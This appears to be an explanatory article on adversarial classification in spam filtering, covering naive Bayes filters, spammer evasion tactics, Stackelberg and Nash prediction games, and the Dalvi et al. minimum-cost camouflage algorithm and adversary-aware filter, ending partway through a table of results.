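# Adversarial classification games from spam filtering: Stackelberg and Nash prediction games

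## Spam filters, spammers and the order of moves

Adversarial classification is the study of classifiers (programs that sort items into classes) when somebody alters the items to make the program sort them wrongly. Spam is the standard example. A filter labels each incoming email as spam or legitimate, and a spammer rewrites messages until they get through. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated this contest as a mathematical game, in which two players each have their own costs and the outcome depends on what both of them do. The "prediction games" of 2009 to 2012 extended the idea, with one player picking the parameters of a model and the other picking a costly change to the data. All of this research aims to compute a filter that still works after the spammer has responded to it.

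The *learner* chooses the filter, and the *attacker* changes messages to get them past it. Knowing how filters worked in the early 2000s helps explain what each player can do.

### How a filter scored a message

These filters learned from examples. Someone sorted old mail into spam and legitimate messages, and a program counted how often each word occurred in each group. In 1998, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues did this with a method called naive Bayes in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. They turned each message into a list of yes-or-no *features*, most of which recorded whether a particular word was present, and kept the 500 most informative.

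Naive Bayes computes the odds that a message is spam given its features. The "naive" part is an assumption that words occur independently of one another within spam, and likewise within legitimate mail. That is false, since "free" and "offer" tend to travel together, but it means the program needs only one ratio per word and not a probability for every possible message. The ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

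log odds of spam = log( P(spam) / P(legit) ) + Σᵢ log( P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit) )

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i, and the first term reflects how common spam is overall. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message.

In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) reported that in his own mail the word "sex" indicated spam with probability .97 and "sexy" with probability .99. With no other evidence, a message containing both had a 99.97% probability of being spam. In natural log odds, "sex" contributes about 3.5 and "sexy" about 4.6, for a total of 8.1. An innocent word with a spam probability of .01 contributes −4.6, which exactly cancels "sexy".

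A naive Bayes filter amounts to a list of weights, one per word, and a threshold. Any classifier of this form is a *linear classifier*. Logistic regression, which the spam literature often calls maximum entropy, is another. Lowd and Meek point out in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) that the two share the same representation and differ in how the program finds the weights. Naive Bayes models how spam and legitimate mail are each generated, whereas logistic regression fits the weights directly to tell them apart. The difference matters little to a spammer, who in both cases needs to bring the sum of a message's weights below the threshold.

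A missed spam irritates the user for a second, but blocking a legitimate message (a *false positive*) may lose them a job offer, and they may never find out. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000), Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues expressed this difference as a single number, λ, which is how many missed spams are as bad as one false positive. If the probabilities are right, the best rule is to block a message only when the odds of spam exceed λ. They took λ = 999 for a filter that deletes what it blocks, which matches the 99.9% certainty that Sahami and colleagues had required. For a filter that returns the message and asks the sender to try a private address, they thought 9 reasonable, or even 1 if the recipient does not mind giving senders extra work.

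The test collection that Androutsopoulos and colleagues used held 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. At the high value, λ = 999, a single false positive is weighted more heavily than letting all 481 spams through, so a filter with even one false positive scores worse than no filter.

A high λ also helps the spammer. On the log scale, λ = 999 puts the threshold at 6.9, so Graham's two-word message, which scores 8.1, is classified as spam. Adding one word worth −4.6 lowers the score to 3.5, and the message gets through. With λ = 9 the threshold is 2.2, and the spammer needs a second innocent word. The more strongly a filter is tuned to avoid false positives, the fewer innocent words the spammer has to add. Lowd and Meek saw something similar when they briefly tried halving their filters' false positive rate from 10% to 5%, which made the filters more vulnerable.

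### What spammers did about it

Spammers tried to lower the sum by adding words with negative weights and removing words with positive ones. *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004), a talk from the anti-spam company Sophos, drew on 28 million spam messages collected between July 2003 and April 2004, of which 80% contained some kind of trickery. A favourite way to add negative weights was "invisible ink", such as a friendly note about last night's dinner in white letters on a white background, which the filter processes but the recipient can't see. To remove positive weights, spammers broke up "Viagra" with HTML comments or zero-width images, so that readers still saw the word but the filter found only fragments with no weights. A spammer can also swap a word for a synonym, and tell people that a product is cheap without writing "free" or "sale".

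Adding innocent words to spam works better if the spammer knows which words are innocent. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu took one short spam that two popular filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, both caught, and padded it with random words to make 1,000 versions for each setting. When they added 100 words from a list of common English, SpamBayes classified 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate. When the 100 words came from a dictionary, it classified none as legitimate, though it labelled nearly all of them "unsure". CRM114 caught every version. The test used only one message and two filters, so it mostly shows that the choice of words matters and that filters differ.

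Lowd and Meek ran the larger test, using filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired, because spammers had already been padding their mail with them and an arbitrary word had become mild evidence of spam. Words that were common in ordinary English text but rare in spam worked much better. About 112 of them would get the median blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 would get it past logistic regression. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed only 29 words for naive Bayes and 9 for logistic regression, although finding the best words took more than 60,000 test messages. Logistic regression was more accurate before the attack but easier to fool with good enough words, because it put very large negative weights on some of them.

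However, spammers lose something by disguising their messages. Graham expected that a spammer who wanted to get past a good word-based filter would be left with something like a bland greeting and a link, which hardly anybody would click. The *transformation cost* is the money, effort or sales content an attacker gives up to change a message. Without it there would be little to analyse, since the spammer could send mail identical to everyone else's.

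### Why this is not ordinary drift

Machine learning usually assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution, so a filter trained on last month's mail should work reasonably well on today's. For naive Bayes, this means that P(word | spam), estimated from the old mail, is still about right for the new mail. Spammers' tricks violate this assumption. Suppose "meeting" was rare in spam during training and so got a strongly negative weight. Spammers find this out and put "meeting" in every message. The word is now common in spam, but the filter still applies the old weight and counts it as evidence that a message is legitimate, when it should now count as evidence of spam.

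Distributions also change for other reasons. Researchers call the general problem *concept drift*. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) describes it as a learning problem that changes over time, so that training data often don't match the data the model is applied to. Such drift is common in spam. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) gives the examples of "christmas", which surges late in the year, and the "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards, which spammers advertised heavily in April 2003 and then dropped. In one user's mail, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month.

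These changes do not depend on the filter. The playing-card spam would have flooded inboxes in April 2003 even if nobody had been filtering. Fawcett treats the arms race with spammers as a separate cause of drift, and Dalvi and colleagues explain why the separation matters. Methods for concept drift let the data change over time, but not as a function of the classifier. A useful test is whether a different filter would change tomorrow's spam. If it would not, the problem is ordinary drift. If spammers would pick different words in response, the learner's choice of filter helps produce the data that the filter will have to classify.

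Testing a filter on later mail also does not show how well it will work once spammers adapt to it. Sahami and colleagues split their data by date, so every test message arrived after the training messages. This accounts for some ordinary drift, but the spammers who sent those messages had not been trying to evade that filter.

Lowd and Meek retrained their two filters on data that included disguised messages, and both recovered roughly their original accuracy against that attack. This was the only effective defence they found. But retraining works after the fact, and they acknowledge assuming (and hoping) that a learner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. The game models instead assume that the learner can predict how the spammer will respond to each possible filter, and so can take that response into account before choosing one.

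### A small game

Suppose the learner can choose between two filters. A *strict* filter deletes anything that looks like bulk mail. A *tolerant* filter moves it to a side folder, where a false positive does much less harm because the user can still find the message. The spammer can send *plain* mail, with the full sales pitch, or *disguised* mail, which is more likely to reach the inbox but sells less. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists the learner's payoff first and the spammer's second.

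| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Tolerant** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

A player's *best response* is the move that gives that player the highest payoff against the other player's move. Against a strict filter, the spammer's best response is to disguise the mail, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0. Against a tolerant filter, it is to send plain mail, for a payoff of 2 rather than 1, because enough people browse the side folder that disguise isn't worth the effort. The learner's best response to either kind of mail is to be strict (4 rather than 3, and 2 rather than 1).

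If both players choose at the same time, neither seeing the other's move, the learner goes strict, because strict is better whatever the spammer does. The spammer can work this out, so it disguises its mail. The result, strict/disguised, gives the learner 2 and the spammer 1. It is the only *Nash equilibrium* in this table, meaning a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone. Tolerant/plain would be better for both, but it is not an equilibrium, because the learner could get 4 by switching to strict while the spammer sends plain mail.

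If the learner instead moves first, the spammer can see which filter it chose before responding. If the learner installs the strict filter, the spammer disguises its mail and the learner gets 2. If the learner installs the tolerant filter, the spammer sends plain mail and the learner gets 3, so the learner should commit to the tolerant filter. This outcome is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader commits first, expecting the follower to see that move and respond as well as it can. The tolerant filter does worse than the strict one against each kind of mail taken separately, but the learner gains by committing to it because the choice changes which kind of mail arrives.

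The learner's commitment must be credible. If the spammer suspects that the learner will switch to the strict filter once plain mail arrives, the spammer will disguise the mail anyway, and the learner's payoff from the tolerant filter will be 1. The spammer gains nothing by moving first in this game. The learner would answer either kind of mail with the strict filter, so the spammer would choose disguise, and the result would again be the Nash outcome.

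### Where the models part ways

Much of the disagreement in this literature is about which version of this game spam filtering most resembles, and most visibly about the order of moves. It is reasonable to have the learner move first, since a deployed filter stays unchanged for a while and a spammer with an account behind it can probe it. But Graham-Cumming told buyers of filters to expect updates at least daily, and a spammer who launches a campaign against a filter that may change overnight seems closer to moving at the same time as the learner. A learner who retrains on past attacks is, in effect, moving second.

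The learner's payoff of 3 depended on knowing the spammer's payoffs. Suppose disguise takes less effort than the learner thinks, so that disguised mail against a tolerant filter earns the spammer 3 instead of 1. The spammer now disguises its mail, and the learner, having committed to tolerance, gets 1, which is less than simultaneous play would have given. Dalvi and colleagues assume that both players know all of each other's parameters, though they grant that this is unlikely in practice and that rough guesses are more plausible. Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter completely and plays optimally but doesn't know that the learner has adjusted it.

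The models also differ on whether the players' interests are exactly opposed. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. The table becomes zero-sum if each of the spammer's payoffs is replaced with the negative of the learner's. The spammer then disguises whatever the learner does, because disguise always lowers the learner's payoff, and the learner's best commitment is strict, for a payoff of 2. Simultaneous play gives the same result, so committing first is no longer an advantage. It was an advantage in the original table only because disguise hurt the learner and also carried a penalty for the spammer, so both were better off without it. Spammers want sales and do not care about the filter's error rate for its own sake, which is a reason to give each player its own payoffs, as Dalvi and colleagues did.

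## The 2004 game: how the spammer finds the cheapest disguise

In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, the learner trains a naive Bayes filter on mail that nobody has tampered with. The spammer then looks at the filter and rewrites its spam to get past it. Legitimate mail stays as it is. Here x is a message (a list of feature values), C(x) is the label the filter gives it, and A(x) is the version the spammer sends.

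### What each player wants

The learner's payoff depends on two sets of numbers. Vᵢ is the cost of measuring feature i, and the learner can leave out a feature whose cost exceeds its benefit. Checking an email for a word takes almost no effort, so V hardly matters for spam. It would matter in counter-terrorism, which Dalvi and colleagues also had in mind, because measuring a feature there can take a large staff and expensive equipment. U_C(label, truth) is what the learner gains or loses by giving a message that label when its true class is truth.

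For the spammer, Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) is the cost of changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′. These costs add up, so the cost W(x, x′) of turning one message into another is the sum over the features that differ. U_A(label, truth) is what the spammer gets from the filter's decision. For their tests on spam, Dalvi and colleagues chose these utilities:

| | Spam blocked | Spam let through | Legitimate mail blocked | Legitimate mail let through |
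|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner** | 1 | −1 | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 1 |
| **Spammer** | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Each player maximises an expected utility:

learner: Σ P(x, y) · [ U_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ Vᵢ ]

spammer: Σ P(x, y) · [ U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

The outer sums run over all messages x and true classes y, and P(x, y) is the probability of each combination before any tampering. The inner sum runs over the features that the filter measures. Both formulas include C(A(x)), the label of the altered message, so each player's choice affects the other's payoff. The game isn't zero-sum, because changing a message lowers the spammer's payoff without raising the learner's, and blocking a job offer lowers the learner's payoff by up to 1,000 without affecting the spammer's.

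### Why they did not compute an equilibrium

Dalvi and colleagues state one theorem about Nash equilibria in this game. Suppose that, for any two messages, the spammer either can turn one into the other at a cost of 1 or cannot do it at all. Under this *binary cost model*, the game always has a Nash equilibrium, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. They omit the proof for lack of space.

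It is also less useful than it sounds, because the calculation needs the exact probability of every possible message, which neither player will have. The 500 yes-or-no features that Sahami and colleagues kept allow 2⁵⁰⁰ possible messages, which is more than 10¹⁵⁰. The cost model is still in use, though. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) represents the changes people can make to their data as a "manipulation graph", which has an edge from one list of features to another only if that change is possible.

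For general costs, Dalvi and colleagues expected equilibria to be intractable. Each of the learner's actions is a whole classifier, which assigns a label to every possible message. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ messages and therefore 2 to the power 2ⁿ classifiers, which is doubly exponential in n. Three words give 8 messages and 256 classifiers, while five give 32 messages and over four billion classifiers. The best algorithms they knew of for general games that are not zero-sum took, at worst, time exponential in the number of actions, and so triply exponential in n. Polynomial algorithms exist for *correlated equilibria*, a looser concept in which players can coordinate through a shared signal, but they are polynomial in the number of actions, so their running time is still doubly exponential in n.

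They also objected that an equilibrium strategy assumes the opponent plays optimally, which they considered highly unrealistic here. Standard game theory gives no advice for when the opponent doesn't. The argument is slightly awkward because the spammer in their own model optimises too, but the spammer only has to optimise against one filter that it can see, which is much easier than equilibrium play.

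At least one version of the game can be analysed despite the size of the action set. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) studied a related game with the same doubly exponential set of classifiers and showed that threshold classifiers with a small number of parameters are enough to characterise its equilibria completely.

Dalvi and colleagues instead played out the moves in the order they thought real contests follow. The learner starts with an ordinary filter, as if there were no spammer. The spammer finds its best plan against that filter, and the learner then finds the best filter against that plan. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, describe this as the first two steps of *best-response dynamics*, in which players take turns and each responds to the other's latest move. In the small game of strict and tolerant filters, these steps lead to the Nash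 outcome. A learner that expects plain mail chooses the strict filter, the spammer disguises its mail, and the learner stays strict. In other games the players can keep changing their moves forever.

### What the spammer knows and believes

Dalvi and colleagues make two assumptions about the spammer's move. The first is *complete information*, which means that the spammer and the learner know each other's costs and utilities, and that the spammer also knows the trained naive Bayes model, including which features it measures and every probability in it. The second is that the spammer thinks the learner is unaware of its presence, so it expects the ordinary filter to judge its altered messages.

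These assumptions are somewhat at odds, because a spammer who knew the learner's payoffs could work out that the learner would gain by adapting, and could prepare for the adapted filter. The learner could then prepare for that, and so on. Assuming that the spammer expects no adaptation stops this after one round, but, as Li and Vorobeychik object, the spammer then never responds optimally to the improved filter.

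Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption of complete information and studied attackers who must learn about a filter by sending it messages. The 2004 spammer is still a useful worst case against the ordinary filter, because a less informed spammer with the same costs and payoffs could not do better.

### From a score to an optimisation problem

While the filter stays fixed, changing one message doesn't affect how the filter classifies another. The spammer's expected utility is a sum over messages, so the spammer can maximise it by choosing the best change to each spam message separately, without searching through every combination of rewrites.

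It begins by checking whether the filter would block the message. The filter compares the learner's expected utility under the two labels, and blocks when

P(spam | x) / P(legit | x) > [ U_C(legit, legit) − U_C(spam, legit) ] / [ U_C(spam, spam) − U_C(legit, spam) ]

In each bracket, the label comes first and the true class second. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the right-hand side is (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5. It rises to 50.5 with a penalty of 100 and 500.5 with a penalty of 1,000. Androutsopoulos and colleagues used a threshold of λ. Here the threshold is roughly half the penalty because the learner also earns 1 for each correct label.

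Taking logarithms turns this into a distance. The *gap* of a message is its log odds of being spam minus the log of the threshold, and the filter blocks the message if the gap is positive. Graham's two-word message, with log odds of 8.1, has a gap of 6.4 when the penalty is 10 and only 1.9 when it is 1,000. If the gap is zero or negative, the message already gets through, so the spammer leaves it unchanged.

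Otherwise the spammer has to close the gap. Naive Bayes adds up one log ratio, or score, per feature, so changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′ lowers the total by

gain = score(xᵢ) − score(xᵢ′)

whatever else the spammer does to the message. Features that the filter does not measure have no gain, so the spammer ignores them. For every possible change, let δ be 1 if the spammer makes it and 0 if not. The spammer's problem is then:

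minimise Σ cost · δ

subject to Σ gain · δ ≥ gap, with at most one new value for each feature

This is an *integer linear program*, a problem in which the objective and the constraints are sums of this kind and the variables must be whole numbers. The limit of one new value per feature matters when features have more than two values. For example, if a feature is a position in the message and its value is the word there, the spammer can put only one new word in that position. Dalvi and colleagues call the resulting message the *minimum cost camouflage* of x, the lowest-cost altered version that the filter accepts.

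Adding up the costs of separate changes is a simplification. Swapping a word for a synonym may lose the spammer almost nothing, but if each feature records whether a word is present, the swap changes two features and the total includes the cost of both. Li and Vorobeychik saw this as a general weakness of simple change costs and proposed a cost function that allows for substitutes. Another way to avoid the problem is to treat word positions as features, as Dalvi and colleagues did when they modelled synonyms.

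### A knapsack in reverse

In the *0-1 knapsack problem*, each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. The spammer instead needs to reach a required total gain at the lowest cost. *Analysis of Divide & Conquer strategies for the 0-1 Minimization Knapsack Problem* (Morales and Martínez, 2019) gives the standard conversion between the two problems, which is to choose what to leave out instead of what to take.

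The same trick turns any knapsack problem into a spammer's problem. Each item becomes a possible change, with a gain equal to the item's weight and a cost equal to its value. The gap is the total weight of all the items minus the weight limit. The changes the spammer leaves out then fit in the bag, and because the spammer minimizes the total cost of the changes it makes, those left out have the highest possible total value. A fast method for solving every spammer's problem would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly too. The knapsack problem is *NP-hard*, which means among other things that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the input. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that finding the cheapest disguise is NP-hard as well.

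This gives the filter little protection. The minimum-cost version of knapsack is only *weakly* NP-hard, as *Small Extended Formulation for Knapsack Cover Inequalities from Monotone Circuits* (2016) notes, so the difficulty comes from numbers with very many digits. There are also efficient methods that get as close to the lowest cost as one likes. The spammer has one of the easier versions of knapsack. A harder one is to find the minimum-cost packing to which no further item can be added. For that problem, Ciccarelli, Furini and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inclusion-wise extremal knapsack problems are (mostly) hard to approximate* that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a solution within even an exponentially large factor of the optimum, unless P = NP.

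### FindMCC

The algorithm of Dalvi and colleagues, FindMCC, starts by rounding the log odds to whole units. If a unit is 0.1, a gap of 1.9 becomes 19. It then uses *dynamic programming*, which solves small versions of a problem, stores the answers and builds larger answers from them. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least w units using only the first i features. Then

F(i, w) = the smallest value of [ cost of the new value + F(i − 1, w − its gain) ]

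over all values that feature i could take without raising the score. Keeping the old value is one of the options, with zero cost and zero gain. If w is zero or less, nothing remains to be done and the cost is 0. If w is still positive when no features are left, the cost is infinite. The answer to the whole problem is F(n, gap), where n is the number of features that the filter measures, and the algorithm also keeps a list of the changes that achieve it.

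The running time is at most proportional to the gap, in units, times the total number of values that all the features can take. For 500 yes-or-no words and a gap of 19 units, that is 19 × 1,000 = 19,000 steps, whereas checking every combination of words would take 2⁵⁰⁰. Dalvi and colleagues call this *pseudo-linear* because the time is linear in the number of features but grows tenfold with each extra decimal place of precision. Rounding makes the answer approximate, but the spammer can make it as precise as it wants by using smaller units. If the spammer rounds every gain down and the gap up, any disguise it finds is sure to work but may cost slightly more than necessary.

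Suppose a blocked message has a gap of 3 and the spammer can make three changes, each affecting a different feature:

| Change | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

FindMCC processes the features one at a time. Each cell below gives the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least the amount at the top of its column.

| Changes available | Reduce by 1 | Reduce by 2 | Reduce by 3 |
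|---|---|---|---|
| None | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A, B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With only A available, any reduction costs 5. Once B is available, a reduction of 1 or 2 costs 2. For a reduction of 3, the spammer can use A alone, which costs 5, or make change B and then use A for the remaining 1, which costs 7 in total. The cell holds the lower cost, 5.

In the last cell, skipping C leaves the cost at 5. Making change C costs 1, and the remaining reduction of 2 must come from A and B, which costs 2 according to the row above. The total is 3, so the cheapest disguise is B plus C. The knapsack view gives the same answer. The three gains add up to 6, so the spammer can leave out changes whose gains total at most 3, and leaving out A saves the most.

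### Whether to bother

The spammer gains ΔU_A = U_A(legit, spam) − U_A(spam, spam) from having a message delivered instead of blocked. It sends the disguised version only if the cheapest disguise costs less than this gain. Otherwise it sends the original, which the filter blocks.

If success is worth 20, the spammer in the example uses both B and C, at a total cost of 3, for a net gain of 17. If success is worth 2.5, the spammer leaves the message unchanged, because using both would cost more than that. Either B or C alone would cost no more than 2.5, but neither is enough to get the message past the filter.

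Later models of evasion keep this rule almost unchanged. One of Li and Vorobeychik's attackers has a fixed budget and keeps its original message if no successful change fits within it. In *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025), a person facing an automated decision makes the cheapest change that secures a favourable result, provided that it costs no more than the result is worth. The 2004 spammer differs only when the cost exactly equals the gain, in which case it leaves its message unchanged.

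Under this rule, the spammer also has no reason to go further below the threshold than it must. This makes sense if it knows the filter exactly. A spammer who was unsure of the threshold would presumably make extra changes to leave some margin. Li and Vorobeychik have a second model, in which the attacker benefits from looking more innocent and weighs this against a penalty for further changes.

### Shortcuts

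Dalvi and colleagues give two ways to reduce the work. One identifies messages that aren't worth disguising before FindMCC runs. It takes the change with the highest gain per unit of cost and checks whether a total cost of ΔU_A at that rate would close the gap. If not, any disguise that works would cost more than success is worth. In the example, B and C have the best rate, 1 unit of gain per unit of cost. When success is worth 2.5, the spammer can gain at most 2.5 for that cost. The gap is 3, so the spammer can give up without filling in the table.

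This test misses some hopeless cases. Suppose change C is unavailable and success is worth 4. At B's rate, spending 4 would more than close the gap, but the spammer can make change B only once. The cheapest disguise is A, which costs 5, more than success is worth. The spammer needs the full calculation to find this out.

The other shortcut helps when many changes have the same cost. The spammer groups the changes by cost and ranks each group by gain, largest first. If several new values of one feature have the same cost, the spammer keeps only the one with the largest gain. Within each group, the spammer then keeps only as many of the top changes as it takes for their gains alone to close the gap. When features record only whether a word is present, this still finds the lowest-cost disguise, because the spammer can always replace a discarded word with a kept one that has the same cost and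 at least as large a gain. For example, if the gap is 1.9 and the best innocent word at some cost has a gain of 4.6, the spammer can ignore every other word at that cost. (The inequalities printed in the paper for this step seem to be reversed.)

The spammer doesn't need the table if all changes cost the same. In the simplest scenario of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer can only add words, and each added word costs 1, so the cheapest disguise is the one that adds the fewest words. The k words with the largest gains have the largest total gain of any k words, so if they fail to close the gap, every other set of k words fails too. The spammer can therefore add words in order of gain, largest first, until the message gets through. This is a *greedy search*, which takes the best-looking option at each step and never goes back. If A, B and C each cost 1, the search picks A and stops.

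The order has to start with the words that have the most negative scores, because those help most, although Dalvi and colleagues describe it as decreasing log odds. For a payoff of 20, their own rule allows at most 19 added words, since the spammer only breaks even at 20, but they give the limit as 20.

When changes differ in cost, greedy search can choose a costlier disguise than necessary, even if it ranks changes by gain per unit of cost. Morales and Martínez give an example that applies directly here. Suppose the gap is 40 units, one word has a gain of 100 and a cost of 4, and another has a gain of 40 and a cost of 2. Greedy search adds the first word because it gains 25 units per unit of cost, compared with 20 for the second, but the second would have closed the gap at half the cost. The spammer therefore needs FindMCC when costs differ, for instance when the cost of adding a word depends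 on its number of characters.

The problem is difficult because the spammer must add a whole word or none. Lowd and Meek showed that if features can take any numerical value, and costs grow in proportion to the change, an attacker who knows the weights needs to alter only the feature with the best ratio of weight to cost. In the example, the spammer would make 40% of the first change, at a cost of 1.6.

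## The 2004 game: the filter's reply and its results

The learner knows the spammer's costs, so it can run FindMCC itself to work out how the spammer would disguise any message. It then has to classify an incoming message x′ that may be the sender's original or a disguised version of another message. Dalvi and colleagues derived the best filter for this situation, still based on naive Bayes, and called it adversary-aware.

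The derivation assumes that the spammer follows its best plan A and that nobody tampered with the training mail. The second assumption rarely holds for real mail, since most of the spam in Graham-Cumming's sample already contained some trick. Dalvi and colleagues also assume that changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it through an intermediate value. This is harmless, because a spammer could always go through the intermediate value if that cost less.

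### Correcting one probability

Naive Bayes weighs four quantities: P(spam), P(legit), P(x′ | spam) and P(x′ | legit). Disguise affects only P(x′ | spam), because the spammer cannot alter legitimate mail and sends as many messages as before. Let P_A(x′ | spam) be the probability that a spam message reads x′ when it arrives. It is the summed probability of every original that ends up as x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with A(x) = x′

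One of those originals may be x′ itself, so the sum splits in two:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) over the other originals that become x′ + I(x′) · P(x′ | spam)

I(x′) is 1 if the spammer would leave x′ unchanged, because it already gets past the filter or isn't worth disguising, and 0 otherwise. The probabilities on the right all come from the ordinary naive Bayes model.

The filter then compares the expected utilities of its two possible labels:

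block: P(spam) · P_A(x′ | spam) · U_C(spam, spam) + P(legit) · P(x′ | legit) · U_C(spam, legit)

accept: P(spam) · P_A(x′ | spam) · U_C(legit, spam) + P(legit) · P(x′ | legit) · U_C(legit, legit)

The algorithm printed in the paper seems to contain an error. The line for blocking uses U_C(legit, spam), the penalty for a missed spam, but it should use U_C(spam, legit), the penalty for a false positive. A filter built from the printed line would leave out the false-positive penalty and block any message more likely to be spam than not. The paper's general formula for expected utility uses the correct term, which keeps the thresholds at 5.5, 50.5 and 500.5.

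Suppose a spammer has one sales pitch and can add two innocent words to it, "meeting" and "agenda", at a cost of 1 each. Each word occurs in half of all legitimate mail. Before any tampering, "meeting" occurs in 5% of spam and "agenda" in 10%. Adding "meeting" lowers a message's score by ln 19 (about 2.9), and adding "agenda" lowers it by ln 9 (about 2.2). Suppose also that the version with both words has a gap of −1, so the ordinary filter narrowly accepts it.

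| Version of the pitch | Gap, ordinary filter | Share of this spam before disguise | Share after disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 4.1 | 85.5% | 0% |
| "meeting" only | 1.2 | 4.5% | 0% |
| "agenda" only | 1.9 | 9.5% | 0% |
| Both words | −1.0 | 0.5% | 100% |

Delivery is worth 20, so the spammer always adds whichever words are missing. The version with both words becomes 200 times as common in spam as it was. This raises its gap by ln 200, or about 5.3, from −1 to 4.3, so the aware filter blocks it. The other versions now have probability zero in spam, so the aware filter accepts them.

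### Finding the originals without listing them

With two words, the learner can check every possible original. But if the spammer can add any word, any combination of a message's words might have been added, so a message with 50 different words has 2⁵⁰ − 1 (over 10¹⁵) possible originals other than itself. Two results from Dalvi and colleagues reduce the number the learner must check.

Lemma 5.1 uses the fact that a spammer doesn't pay for changes it doesn't need. If x′ is the cheapest disguise of some original, then undoing any one of the changes must bring the message back above the threshold:

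gap(x′) + score(original value) − score(value in x′) > 0

Each change the spammer made must have been needed to get the message through, because otherwise the spammer could have skipped it and saved its cost. In the example, undoing "meeting" raises the gap from −1 to 1.9 and undoing "agenda" raises it to 1.2, so both words are candidates. A word that lowers the score by only 0.5 is not a candidate, because the gap without it would be −0.5 and the message would still have got through.

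The lemma leaves a list of candidate changes, but the number of combinations can still be exponential. Theorem 5.2 deals with half-finished disguises. Suppose x′ is the cheapest disguise of an original, and take a message in which some of the necessary changes have already been made and others have not. The theorem states that x′ is the cheapest disguise of that message too. If there were a cheaper one, the spammer could have made the early changes to the original and then switched to it, for less than the cost of x′. (The proof passes over ties, so the spammer has to choose consistently between equally cheap disguises.)

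This lets the learner test changes one at a time. It undoes a single candidate change and runs FindMCC to see whether the spammer would turn the result back into x′. If not, no original that involves this change, alone or with others, leads to x′, and the learner can drop the change from the list. Every remaining possible original is x′ with some combination of the surviving changes undone.

The survivors give a lower and an upper bound on the sum over altered originals. Because naive Bayes multiplies one probability per feature, undoing change i multiplies P(x′ | spam) by a ratio

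rᵢ = P(original value | spam) / P(value in x′ | spam)

For the lower bound, the learner counts only the originals that differ from x′ in one feature, since it has already checked that those lead to x′. For the upper bound, it assumes that every combination of surviving changes does. Undoing several changes multiplies their ratios, and the product (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)… expands into exactly one term for each combination, including a 1 for undoing nothing. Subtracting that 1 gives

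P(x′ | spam) · Σ rᵢ ≤ sum over altered originals ≤ P(x′ | spam) · [ Π (1 + rᵢ) − 1 ]

If a feature could have had several original values, rᵢ is the sum of their ratios. The paper's printed upper bound omits the factor P(x′ | spam). The inequality still holds, because a probability is at most 1, but any particular message is so improbable that the bound would be far too loose to use.

In the example, the ratios are 19 for "meeting" and 9 for "agenda". If p is P(x′ | spam), the lower bound is 28p and the upper bound is (20 × 10 − 1)p = 199p. The true sum equals the upper bound, because the original with neither word also becomes x′ and contributes 171p. If the spammer could also add a third word, with a gain of 4.5 and a cost of 1.5, a spammer starting with neither word would add that word instead of the pair, which has a cost of 2. The true sum would then equal the lower bound.

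The filter blocks a message if the lower bound is enough to justify blocking, and accepts it if even the upper bound is not enough. Otherwise, it can search the combinations if there are few of them. Dalvi and colleagues used only the lower bound in their experiments and say it worked well. The lower bound is enough in the example, where adding p for x′ itself gives 29p and a gap of 2.4. When the lower bound is wrong, it understates the evidence for spam, so its errors are missed spam rather than false positives.

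### The tests on email

Dalvi and colleagues ran the filter on two collections. The first, Ling-Spam, which Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used, has 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. The second, Email-Data, has 642 legitimate messages about conferences or jobs and 789 spams. They used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing each collection into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine.

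The spammer again earned 20 for each delivered spam and could alter messages in one of three ways, depending on the scenario. In "add words", each added word cost 1. In "add length", each added character cost 0.1, as if the spammer paid for bandwidth. In "synonym", the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 each. The results on Ling-Spam at each false-positive penalty are below, with missed spams before the slash and false positives after it.

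| Attack | Filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Naive Bayes | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Add words | Naive Bayes | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Add words | Aware | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Add length | Naive Bayes | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Add length | Aware | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
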